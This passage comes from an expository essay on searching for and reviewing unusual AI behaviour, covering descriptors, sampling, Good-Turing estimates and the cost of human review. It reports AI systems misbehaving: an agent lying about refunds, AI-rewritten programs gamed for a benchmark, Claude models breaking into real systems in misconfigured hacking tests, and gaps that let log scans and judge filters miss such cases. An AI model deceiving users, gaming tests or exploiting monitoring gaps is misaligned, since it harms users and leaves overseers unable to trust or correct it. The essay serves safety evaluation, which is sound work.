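But a person may not see what makes a strange behaviour different. Someone who reads one chat from each complaint agent without knowing the refund terms will probably judge the agents to be alike. A descriptor trained on that answer would put the honest agent and the liar in the same cell again. An employee who knows the terms would tell the two agents apart, so the choice of people probably matters more than the number of answers they give. Wang and colleagues list handling people's different preferences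 as future work.

Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong answers by reversing some at random. Reversing 5% made little difference, and with 20% reversed QDHF still did better on the robot arm than methods that used no judgements. These results suggest that QDHF can tolerate some careless labelling. They don't show whether it can tolerate a blind spot that all the labellers share, because the labellers would then tend to make the same mistakes rather than random ones.

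Real people compared QDHF's images with those from ordinary sampling. They judged QDHF's images more varied in about 67% of answers and less varied in 25%. The images differed in ways that were easy to see, such as the size of a bear or the landscape behind it. But the harm in a behaviour often lies in its consequences, which a short clip may not show. Similarity judgements therefore seem more useful for supplementing axes that people set by hand than for replacing them.

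### Counting how often each line runs

When the system under test is an ordinary program, the descriptor can come from the program's execution. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that AI models had rewritten to score better on a benchmark, such as programs that schedule database transactions. The tool, AIChilles, keeps the original and rewritten programs fixed and varies the workload, the task given to both. It looks for workloads on which the rewritten program crashes, runs much slower, uses much more memory or gives a worse answer than the original.

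AIChilles stores the workloads in a MAP-Elites archive. Fitness is how much worse the rewritten program does, and the descriptor is how many times each line of its code runs. Zhou and colleagues found that this descriptor exposed a larger number of distinct weaknesses than two alternatives, the distance between workloads and the set of paths that the program takes through its code.

One of their crashes shows how distance between workloads can be misleading. The program decides how many copies to make of each "expert", a component of a large AI model, so that no processor gets overloaded. The original adds one copy at a time, while the rewritten version fills up to 20 places at a time from a list of the busiest experts. With 8 experts and 288 places to fill, the list has only 8 entries, so the program reads past its end and crashes. By the same logic, 19 experts should cause a crash and 20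 should not, although these two workloads are almost identical. Workloads with 100 and 200 experts are much further apart, and neither should trigger this fault.

The set of paths misses other faults. A loop uses the same lines of code whether it runs ten times or ten million times, but ten million repetitions may halt a server. Slowdowns were the most common weakness in the study, so it makes sense that counting repetitions helped.

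Across 30 rewritten programs, AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 slowdowns, 11 excessive uses of memory, 7 failures such as crashes and 6 worse answers. The weaknesses are real, because the tool runs the original and rewritten programs and compares the results, but the number of distinct ones is less certain. Zhou and colleagues count two failures as the same weakness if the same function, identified from line counts, dominates both runs. This measure of success is closely related to the descriptor that won the comparison, so it may have favoured that descriptor. The comparison would be fairer if programmers traced each failure to its cause.

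Line counts also don't transfer easily to trained policies. A neural network typically performs the same operations whether it gives honest advice or lies, so its line counts would be nearly identical. Its internal activity does differ, and Q-DEG, the robot-testing method, used that activity as its descriptor. For an AI agent, the descriptor might be the sequence of commands it runs, though an agent can also do harm with an ordinary sequence.

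### Comparing equal-sized samples of failures

A search that finds 216 failures will usually cover more kinds of failure than one that finds 73, because it has more chances. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. They tested language models with harmful requests. They also tested assistants that recommend places to drivers or operate a car's windows and lights. Their method, STELLAR-D, rewards test prompts that differ from earlier failures. They compared it with an older version that only looked for failures.

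To compare the variety of the failures, they did the following for each system:

1. Pool the failures from all the methods and group them into clusters by the meaning of the prompt and the reply.
2. Find the method with the fewest failures and call that number N.
3. Draw N failures at random from each method.
4. Measure how many clusters the sample reaches and how evenly it is spread among them.
5. Repeat the draw 20 times and average the results.

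The measure of evenness in step 4 is normalised entropy:

evenness = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log k

Here k is the number of clusters and pᵢ is the share of the sample in cluster i. Suppose eight failures fall into four clusters. If each cluster has two failures, the evenness is 1. If one cluster has five and the others have one each, the evenness is 0.77, although both samples reach every cluster.

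The older version found the most failures overall, but its samples reached only 72% of the clusters on average, while the best-balanced version of STELLAR-D reached 78%. On a BMW navigation assistant, that version found about 147 failures per run, compared with 196 for the older version and 125 for random testing.

Random testing also reached 78% of the clusters, and its evenness matched STELLAR-D's at 0.89. So the reward for diversity seems to have restored the variety that searching for failures had removed, without adding more. That is still useful, because STELLAR-D usually found more failures than random testing did. STELLAR-D may have added no more variety than random testing partly because it rewards distance between prompts, and very different prompts can draw the same faulty reply, much as AIChilles's distant workloads could run the same code.

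Equal-sized samples suit a reviewer who has time to read, say, 70 failures and wants them varied. They are less suitable for a developer who wants to fix every kind of failure, because they leave out whatever a productive search found beyond the first N.

The clusters come only from failures that at least one of the methods found, so a kind of failure that all the methods missed has no cluster. On one system, STELLAR-D's samples reached 100% of the clusters, but the system may also fail in ways that none of the methods found.

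### Why a full archive doesn't guarantee safety

A full archive has at least one example for every combination of measurements in the grid. It can't contain everything a system might do within each cell, as the two complaint agents show. It also can't show how often the system would behave in each of these ways.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files once in every 100,000 runs. If testers watch 10,000 random runs, the chance that they see it at least once is

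1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. They would need roughly 300,000 runs for a 95% chance. If customers start a million runs a day, the agent will delete somebody's files about ten times a day. Testers who saw nothing go wrong in 10,000 runs can't even rule out a rate 30 times as high, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

A search that builds on near misses might need no more than 500 attempts to find an agent deleting files. This is the best argument for searching rather than sampling at random. But the result doesn't mean the agent deletes files once in 500 runs, because the search favours unusual situations. An archive might hold one agent that deletes files once in 100 runs and another that does so once in 100,000, and each would fill one cell.

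To measure how often a behaviour occurs, testers have to count it in a random sample of ordinary use. The search still helps, because they now know what to count and can check a large sample automatically. Frequency matters less if someone is trying to cause the behaviour. A prompt that ordinary users would never write is still dangerous if an attacker can find and publish it, so for Rainbow Teaming's prompts it is often enough to know that the failure is possible.

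### Estimating what nobody has seen

Random testing has another advantage, which is that the results can be used to estimate how much is still missing. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item will be of a new kind is

U = f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of items so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen logs and 30 kinds of behaviour appear once each, the chance that the next log shows something new is about 30 ÷ 200 = 15%.

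This works because a log would be new to someone who had read the other 199 only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 30 of the 200 logs.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the Good-Turing estimate from ecologists, who use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. He applied it to fuzzing, which tests software for faults by generating huge numbers of inputs. A week of fuzzing without finding a fault doesn't show that there are none. But if every fault would count as something new, the chance that the next input reveals a fault can't be higher than the chance that it reveals anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error.

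That bound can take a long time to become reassuring. Böhme describes a client who wants the chance to be below one in 100 million. Even if only one kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate wouldn't fall that low until the fuzzer had run 100 million inputs.

The estimate also depends on how people define a kind. If the reviewer of the 200 logs files everything under "completed the task" or "did not complete the task", both kinds will soon appear many times and the estimate will be zero. The reviewer would file a lie about refunds under "completed the task". The estimate therefore misses the same differences in behaviour as the descriptor.

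Good-Turing assumes that the items are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. A search that learns from its results breaks this assumption in several ways:

- It makes small changes to stored candidates, so one unusual find soon has many near copies. Kinds that had appeared once now appear several times, and the estimate may be too low.
- A stepping stone can suddenly bring new kinds within reach. In the delivery-robot example, the search had little chance of producing the robot that rode in traffic until it had stored the one that led to it.
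- A MAP-Elites archive holds one candidate per cell. If somebody applies the formula to the archive itself, every kind appears exactly once and the estimate is always 100%. They would have to use the record of every candidate the search tried, including the discards.

Böhme acknowledges this problem, which he calls adaptive bias, but his tests suggest that it isn't always serious. In a study he calls preliminary, he ran AFL, a popular fuzzer that keeps and modifies inputs that reach new code, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became less biased and more precise as the number of inputs grew. But a fuzzer can try far more inputs than a search that has to run a language model or a robot simulator each time, so the bias may fade less in those searches.

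Even a perfect estimate would give only the chance that the search's next attempt finds something new, while a reviewer wants to know the chance that a user will encounter something new. The two chances are equal only if the search generates each situation as often as users do, and a good search is designed to generate situations at different rates.

### What it means to find nothing

How much an absence of findings should reassure us depends on how likely the method was to find a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model has a hidden fault, and the method never raises false alarms. If the method finds nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is

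p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the chance beforehand and d is the chance that the method would have detected the fault. If d is 90%, the remaining chance is about 1%. If d is 20%, it is about 8%, so the search has hardly changed anything. Planted faults, such as those in AuditBench, are a way to estimate d.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on this kind of reasoning. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report considers it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour broadly and has gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately bad training, a review of how the models were trained, and an assessment of the models themselves. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested.

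METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they attribute this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In the formula, this means they doubt that d is high.

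The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much harm, an equally clean report on a more capable model should reassure people less.

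Anthropic's search of its own logs missed a serious incident. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. The scan used an AI agent to look for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missed transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

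Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first scan provided, and finding the known incidents again was a sensible check. But all four came from tests built by the same outside company, so they are a narrow sample of what the scan might need to detect. The first pass also removed about 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any, and it would have removed those in which an agent did something equally serious without going online.

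## What the searches cost in reviewers' time

Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, more than people could have read. At two minutes each, one person would need about 150 working years. Searches for unusual behaviour usually collect only hundreds or thousands of items, but somebody still has to look at them, and most of the six cases include little information about how long that takes.

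| Case | What people looked at | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved programs | scores, videos and code | the anecdotes give no times |
| ReQueST | nothing in the original experiments, where a program supplied the labels; 700 clips in the later test with contractors | about 10 hours, plus 160 hours exploring the arena |
| MADRID | replays of the highest-ranked situations | not reported |
| Rainbow Teaming | 100 replies, each labelled by four people | a single session |
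| ACD | at most 1,317 answers | at most about 21 hours |
| Hodoscope | at most 12 actions per discovery | under 10 minutes per discovery |

People spent these hours on different kinds of work. ReQueST's contractors produced training data, and the ACD participants marked answers. Only Zhong and colleagues report how long people took to get from unread logs to a confirmed problem, and they used a tool they had built.

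The searches save reviewers time partly because reviewers read single actions instead of whole logs. In the searches' ranked lists, the text before the first problem totalled 2% to 5% of one average log. A reviewer who works this way could miss misbehaviour spread over many innocent-looking steps, such as when an agent copies a password early on and misuses it much later.

### A budget for a full archive

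If a reviewer needs two minutes for each item, the most that ACD's survey allowed, a 10 by 10 archive takes 3 hours 20 minutes to review. Adding two more axes with ten intervals each increases the archive to 10,000 cells and the review time to about 333 hours, more than eight weeks of full-time work.

One reviewer may not be enough, because any two of the people who labelled replies for Rainbow Teaming disagreed about one reply in six. If a second person reviews everything and a third settles disagreements at that rate, reviewing the small archive takes about 7 hours 15 minutes and the large one about 720 hours. Each new version of the model needs a new review, because the existing archive describes only the previous version.

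Two minutes is only a convenient assumption. A developer can read one of Marple's sentences in seconds, but a long agent log might take an hour.

The total also doesn't show whether the time was well spent. A rough measure is the number of new problems that a reviewer recognises per hour:

yield per hour = 60 × p × r ÷ t

Here p is the chance that an item is both new and bad, r is the chance that the reviewer recognises it, and t is the minutes per item. The invented numbers below illustrate how added diversity can raise or lower the yield.

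| Archive | p | r | t | Finds per hour | Hours per find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | 2 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| More varied, equally easy to judge | 6% | 50% | 2 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| More varied, but harder to judge | 6% | 30% | 4 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| More varied, but mostly irrelevant | 0.5% | 50% | 2 | 0.075 | 13.3 |

Rainbow Teaming checks for near copies to try to get the result in the second row. The third row describes behaviour so unfamiliar that people need longer to understand it and still miss what is wrong. The maze without outer walls is an example of the fourth row.

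The formula leaves out severity, so a spelling mistake counts as much as a deleted database. It also treats p as fixed, although p falls during a review because once a reviewer has seen one agent copy code from git's history, a second case is no longer new.

### Fatigue

Reviewers also get tired, which probably lowers r and raises t. Researchers have worked on this problem for decades in interactive evolution, where a person instead of a fitness score decides which candidates will breed, usually because nobody can write a formula for a pleasing picture or melody.

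Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and called human fatigue the biggest remaining problem. People usually manage 10 or 20 generations at most. One system in the survey shows 20 pictures at a time, so a person using it would see 200 to 400 pictures, far fewer than the 10,000 items in the large archive.

Takagi also describes tests of ways to make rating easier. Rating on a few broad levels tired people significantly less than rating on a fine scale, and simulations suggested that the lost precision did little harm within the first 10 or 20 generations. Sounds and films were harder to rate than still pictures, because people had to compare each one with earlier ones from memory. Reviewers who watch robots have the same difficulty, so a drawing of each robot's path might help them.

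Reviewers' standards can also drift. People rate candidates against others in the same generation, so they may give the same candidate a different score later. A reviewer who has just watched twenty robots hit walls might approve one that only brushes past a pedestrian. A team can check for this by showing reviewers some candidates again later.

Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, kept a large population but showed the user only a small part of it, and asked for a favourite every few generations. This cut the user's evaluations tenfold compared with a standard method that used a small population. Their method suits someone who wants one good design, but a reviewer may need to see the candidates it doesn't show.

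Lehman connects fatigue to AI safety. People who breed robot controllers could reject those with harmful side effects that the fitness score doesn't measure, but the work is monotonous and exhausting. He suggests training models to predict people's choices, or sharing the task among many people.

### Picbreeder

The website Picbreeder, which opened in 2007, divided the work of breeding pictures among its visitors. A visitor saw 15 pictures, selected the ones they liked and got a new set bred from them. Visitors could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

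Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that users had published more than 7,500 pictures by 2010, after making over 155,000 selections. The average published picture took about 20 generations in one user's session, or about 151 including earlier users' work. Fewer than 2% of the top-rated pictures had taken 20 generations or fewer, the limit that Takagi gives for one person.

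People can therefore hand over a search when they get tired. But a few people did much of the work on Picbreeder. The site had over 85,000 visits but just over 500 registered users, and ten of them published over half of the top-rated pictures. One user published more than 2,500 pictures. Stanley writes in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years.

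Picbreeder's users also followed their own tastes, so nobody had to examine the dull pictures. Skipping them is fine for art, but in a safety review a dull-looking item may be the important one.

### Letting novelty search propose the candidates

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, combined interactive evolution with novelty search. They used the same two mazes as the 2008 experiment. The user saw 12 robots at a time, each drawn as a trail through the maze, selected the promising ones and chose one of three operations:

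- Step bred the next set directly from the selected robots.
- Novelty ran a novelty search that started from the selected robots, and came back with a set that behaved differently from those found earlier in the session.
- Optimize bred the selected robots for closeness to the goal.

Six people who knew evolutionary algorithms each solved each maze five times. Another test used five people and left out the Novelty button. The table shows the average number of robots the computer ran, and the number of choices people made, for each solution.

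| Method | Medium map, robots | Medium map, choices | Hard map, robots | Hard map, choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 30 | 7,481 | 32 |
| Person without it | 12,741 | 149 | 24,447 | 1,180 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | none | 33,320 | none |

With novelty search, people took about five minutes on average on the medium map and seven on the hard one. Without it, they generally couldn't finish in one sitting. The number of choices behind the 1,180 figure varied enormously between runs, so the exact ratio on the hard map doesn't mean much, but the saving is clearly large.

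Woolley and Stanley tested whether people did better only because they could see the way through the maze. They ran an automatic search that gave robots credit for each point they passed along the correct route. It still needed about 22,600 robots on the medium map and 27,000 on the hard one, so knowing the route doesn't explain the whole advantage. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice subtler signs, such as whether a robot's path is smooth or has needless loops.

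This is good evidence that novelty search can save human effort when people choose what to build on. It's weaker evidence about reviewing unjudged behaviour, because these users had a goal marked on the map and could see each trail at a glance. Their choices also left the dead ends nearly empty. This was efficient in the maze, but a reviewer who steers a search away from apparent dead ends will miss any strange behaviour there.

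*Boosting Interactive Evolution Using Human Computation* found that paid workers, too, achieved more for their effort when an algorithm first produced a diverse set of pictures for them to develop.

### Finding confident errors on a fixed budget

Other researchers have studied how to find the mistakes a classifier makes with high confidence, which they call unknown unknowns, when people can check only a limited number of its answers. Checking the answers the classifier is unsure about is a poor way to find these mistakes.

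One option is to pay people to search for a model's mistakes. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes a game called Beat the Machine, in which people submitted web addresses that might fool a hate-speech classifier. The payment favoured confident mistakes from a variety of sites.

In the method of Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, an algorithm chooses what people check. One of their classifiers had learned from pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black, so it confidently labelled many other dogs as cats. The method works as follows:

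1. Collect the items that the classifier placed in one class, such as "cat", with more than 65% confidence.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Have a person check one item from each group.
4. Choose the group with the highest average payoff so far plus a bonus, which is larger for groups that people have checked less.
5. Have a person check a random item from that group, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

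Steps 3 to 5 treat the choice of group as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while playing. The payoff for each check is

payoff = (1 if the classifier was wrong, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × cost

where the cost runs from 0 to 1. For texts it rises with length, so a mistake in the longest text earns 0.8 and a correct answer there loses 0.2. Old results count for less as a group runs out. If a group had 50 unchecked items at the time of a result and has 40 now, that result has a weight of 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8.

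Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed people to check 20% of the items. On the pictures, their method did better than checking at random, checking the least confident answers, or checking the pictures least like the training data. It repeatedly chose pictures from the groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and chose few of white cats. Checking the pictures least like the training data worked poorly, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found with agent logs, where distance alone was also a bad guide to what people should read.

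The method relies on mistakes coming in clusters that the available features can separate. It would find an isolated mistake only by luck.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, point out that this payoff is as high for the tenth similar mistake as for the first. They instead reward a set of mistakes for how well it covers the items that people might give the classifier:

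utility = sum over all items of (confidence × similarity to the nearest mistake found)

Suppose there are three items, each with a confidence of 0.9. The first mistake has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to them, so the utility is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. Adding a near copy with similarities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 raises the utility by only 0.09, because it improves coverage of just the second item. Adding a different mistake instead, with similarities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, raises it by 0.72, eight times as much.

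The algorithm doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so it multiplies the chance that an item is a mistake by the coverage it would add, and has a person check the item with the highest result. It then updates the chance for that item's group:

chance of a mistake = (λ × initial estimate + mistakes found) ÷ (λ + items checked)

The number λ sets how much the initial estimate counts. If λ is 5, the initial estimate is 20%, and people find three mistakes in five checks, the new estimate is (1 + 3) ÷ 10 = 40%.

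On four sets of texts and pictures, this method scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit method. It reached an average of 60.9% of the utility of a similar search that knew every mistake in advance. Bansal and Weld measured success by their own utility, which the bandit method was not designed to maximise, so the choice of measure explains part of the higher score. The pictures each method found are more persuasive evidence, because the bandit's first five were mostly similar-looking tabby cats near a cage, while the coverage method found a more varied set.

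A reviewer could use either method by answering "acceptable" or "unacceptable" instead of "cat" or "dog", but these judgements take longer. Most people can immediately give the right answer for a picture of a cat. A reviewer of unjudged behaviour first has to work out what the rule should be, and different reviewers may reach different answers.

### Grouping, filtering and stopping early

If 10,000 items fall into 200 groups, showing reviewers one example per group cuts the review from 333 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes. But reviewers can miss an unjudged behaviour that is grouped with ordinary ones, as they easily would if the agent that lied about refunds were grouped with honest agents. If a tenth of a group's members lie, one random example has a 10% chance of showing a liar, and three examples have a 27% chance. Reading a few examples from each large group therefore seems worthwhile.

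The groups also depend on settings that reviewers may have no good way to choose. Zhong and colleagues tried a clustering program whose best minimum cluster size was 128 for one set of logs, 256 for another and 2 for the third.

A judge model can also save time by filtering the items first. If it sends 5% of the 10,000 items to reviewers, they need about 17 hours. But they never see behaviour that looks acceptable to the judge, as copying from git's history did to Claude. This is probably the most dangerous of the shortcuts for finding behaviour that people have not yet judged.

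Predicting people's scores to spare them work is an older idea than language models. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, estimated users' scores for designs of a tiny vibrating machine part, in one case with only four simple rules. Takagi's survey gives reasons for caution. One team found it very hard to train a neural network to screen out unmusical melodies. Another displayed candidates in order of predicted score, which worked well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue when people tried it.

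It helps for reviewers to read a random sample of the items that the filter rejects, as it does with the candidates that a search discards. Reading a hundred rejected items takes 3 hours 20 minutes, and each serious behaviour they find is a reason to change the filter.

The remaining shortcut is to stop before reading everything. Lakkaraju and colleagues fixed the number of checks in advance, as did Bansal and Weld, so neither study tested when to stop, but their formulas suggest possible rules. If each check subtracts 1 from the payoff, the first formula gives an average payoff above zero only when the chance of a mistake is above 20%, so a team could stop once its estimate for every group falls below 20%. Under the second formula, finds in familiar regions add less and less, so a team could stop when no remaining item is likely to add much.

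A simpler rule is to stop after 50 items in a row without a find, but this often ends a review too early. If one item in 100 would lead to a find, the chance that the next 50 contain none is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A run of 300 random items without a find would be much better evidence that the rate is below 1%, but reviewing them takes ten hours. Even then, the reviewer may have seen a problem without recognising it.

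Reviewers who stop early miss rare behaviour and whatever is ranked last, such as habits that every group shares in Hodoscope's list, or strange conduct that doesn't lead to a conceded goal in MADRID's. A long run of harmless items near the top of either list is weak evidence of what is at the bottom.

A team with 20 hours has time for 600 two-minute reviews. It could spend 400 on the top of a ranked list, 100 on random items that the ranking or filter would have hidden, and 100 on second opinions. This split is a guess, but the team should set aside time for the random items before it starts, because otherwise the ranked list will probably take up all 20 hours.
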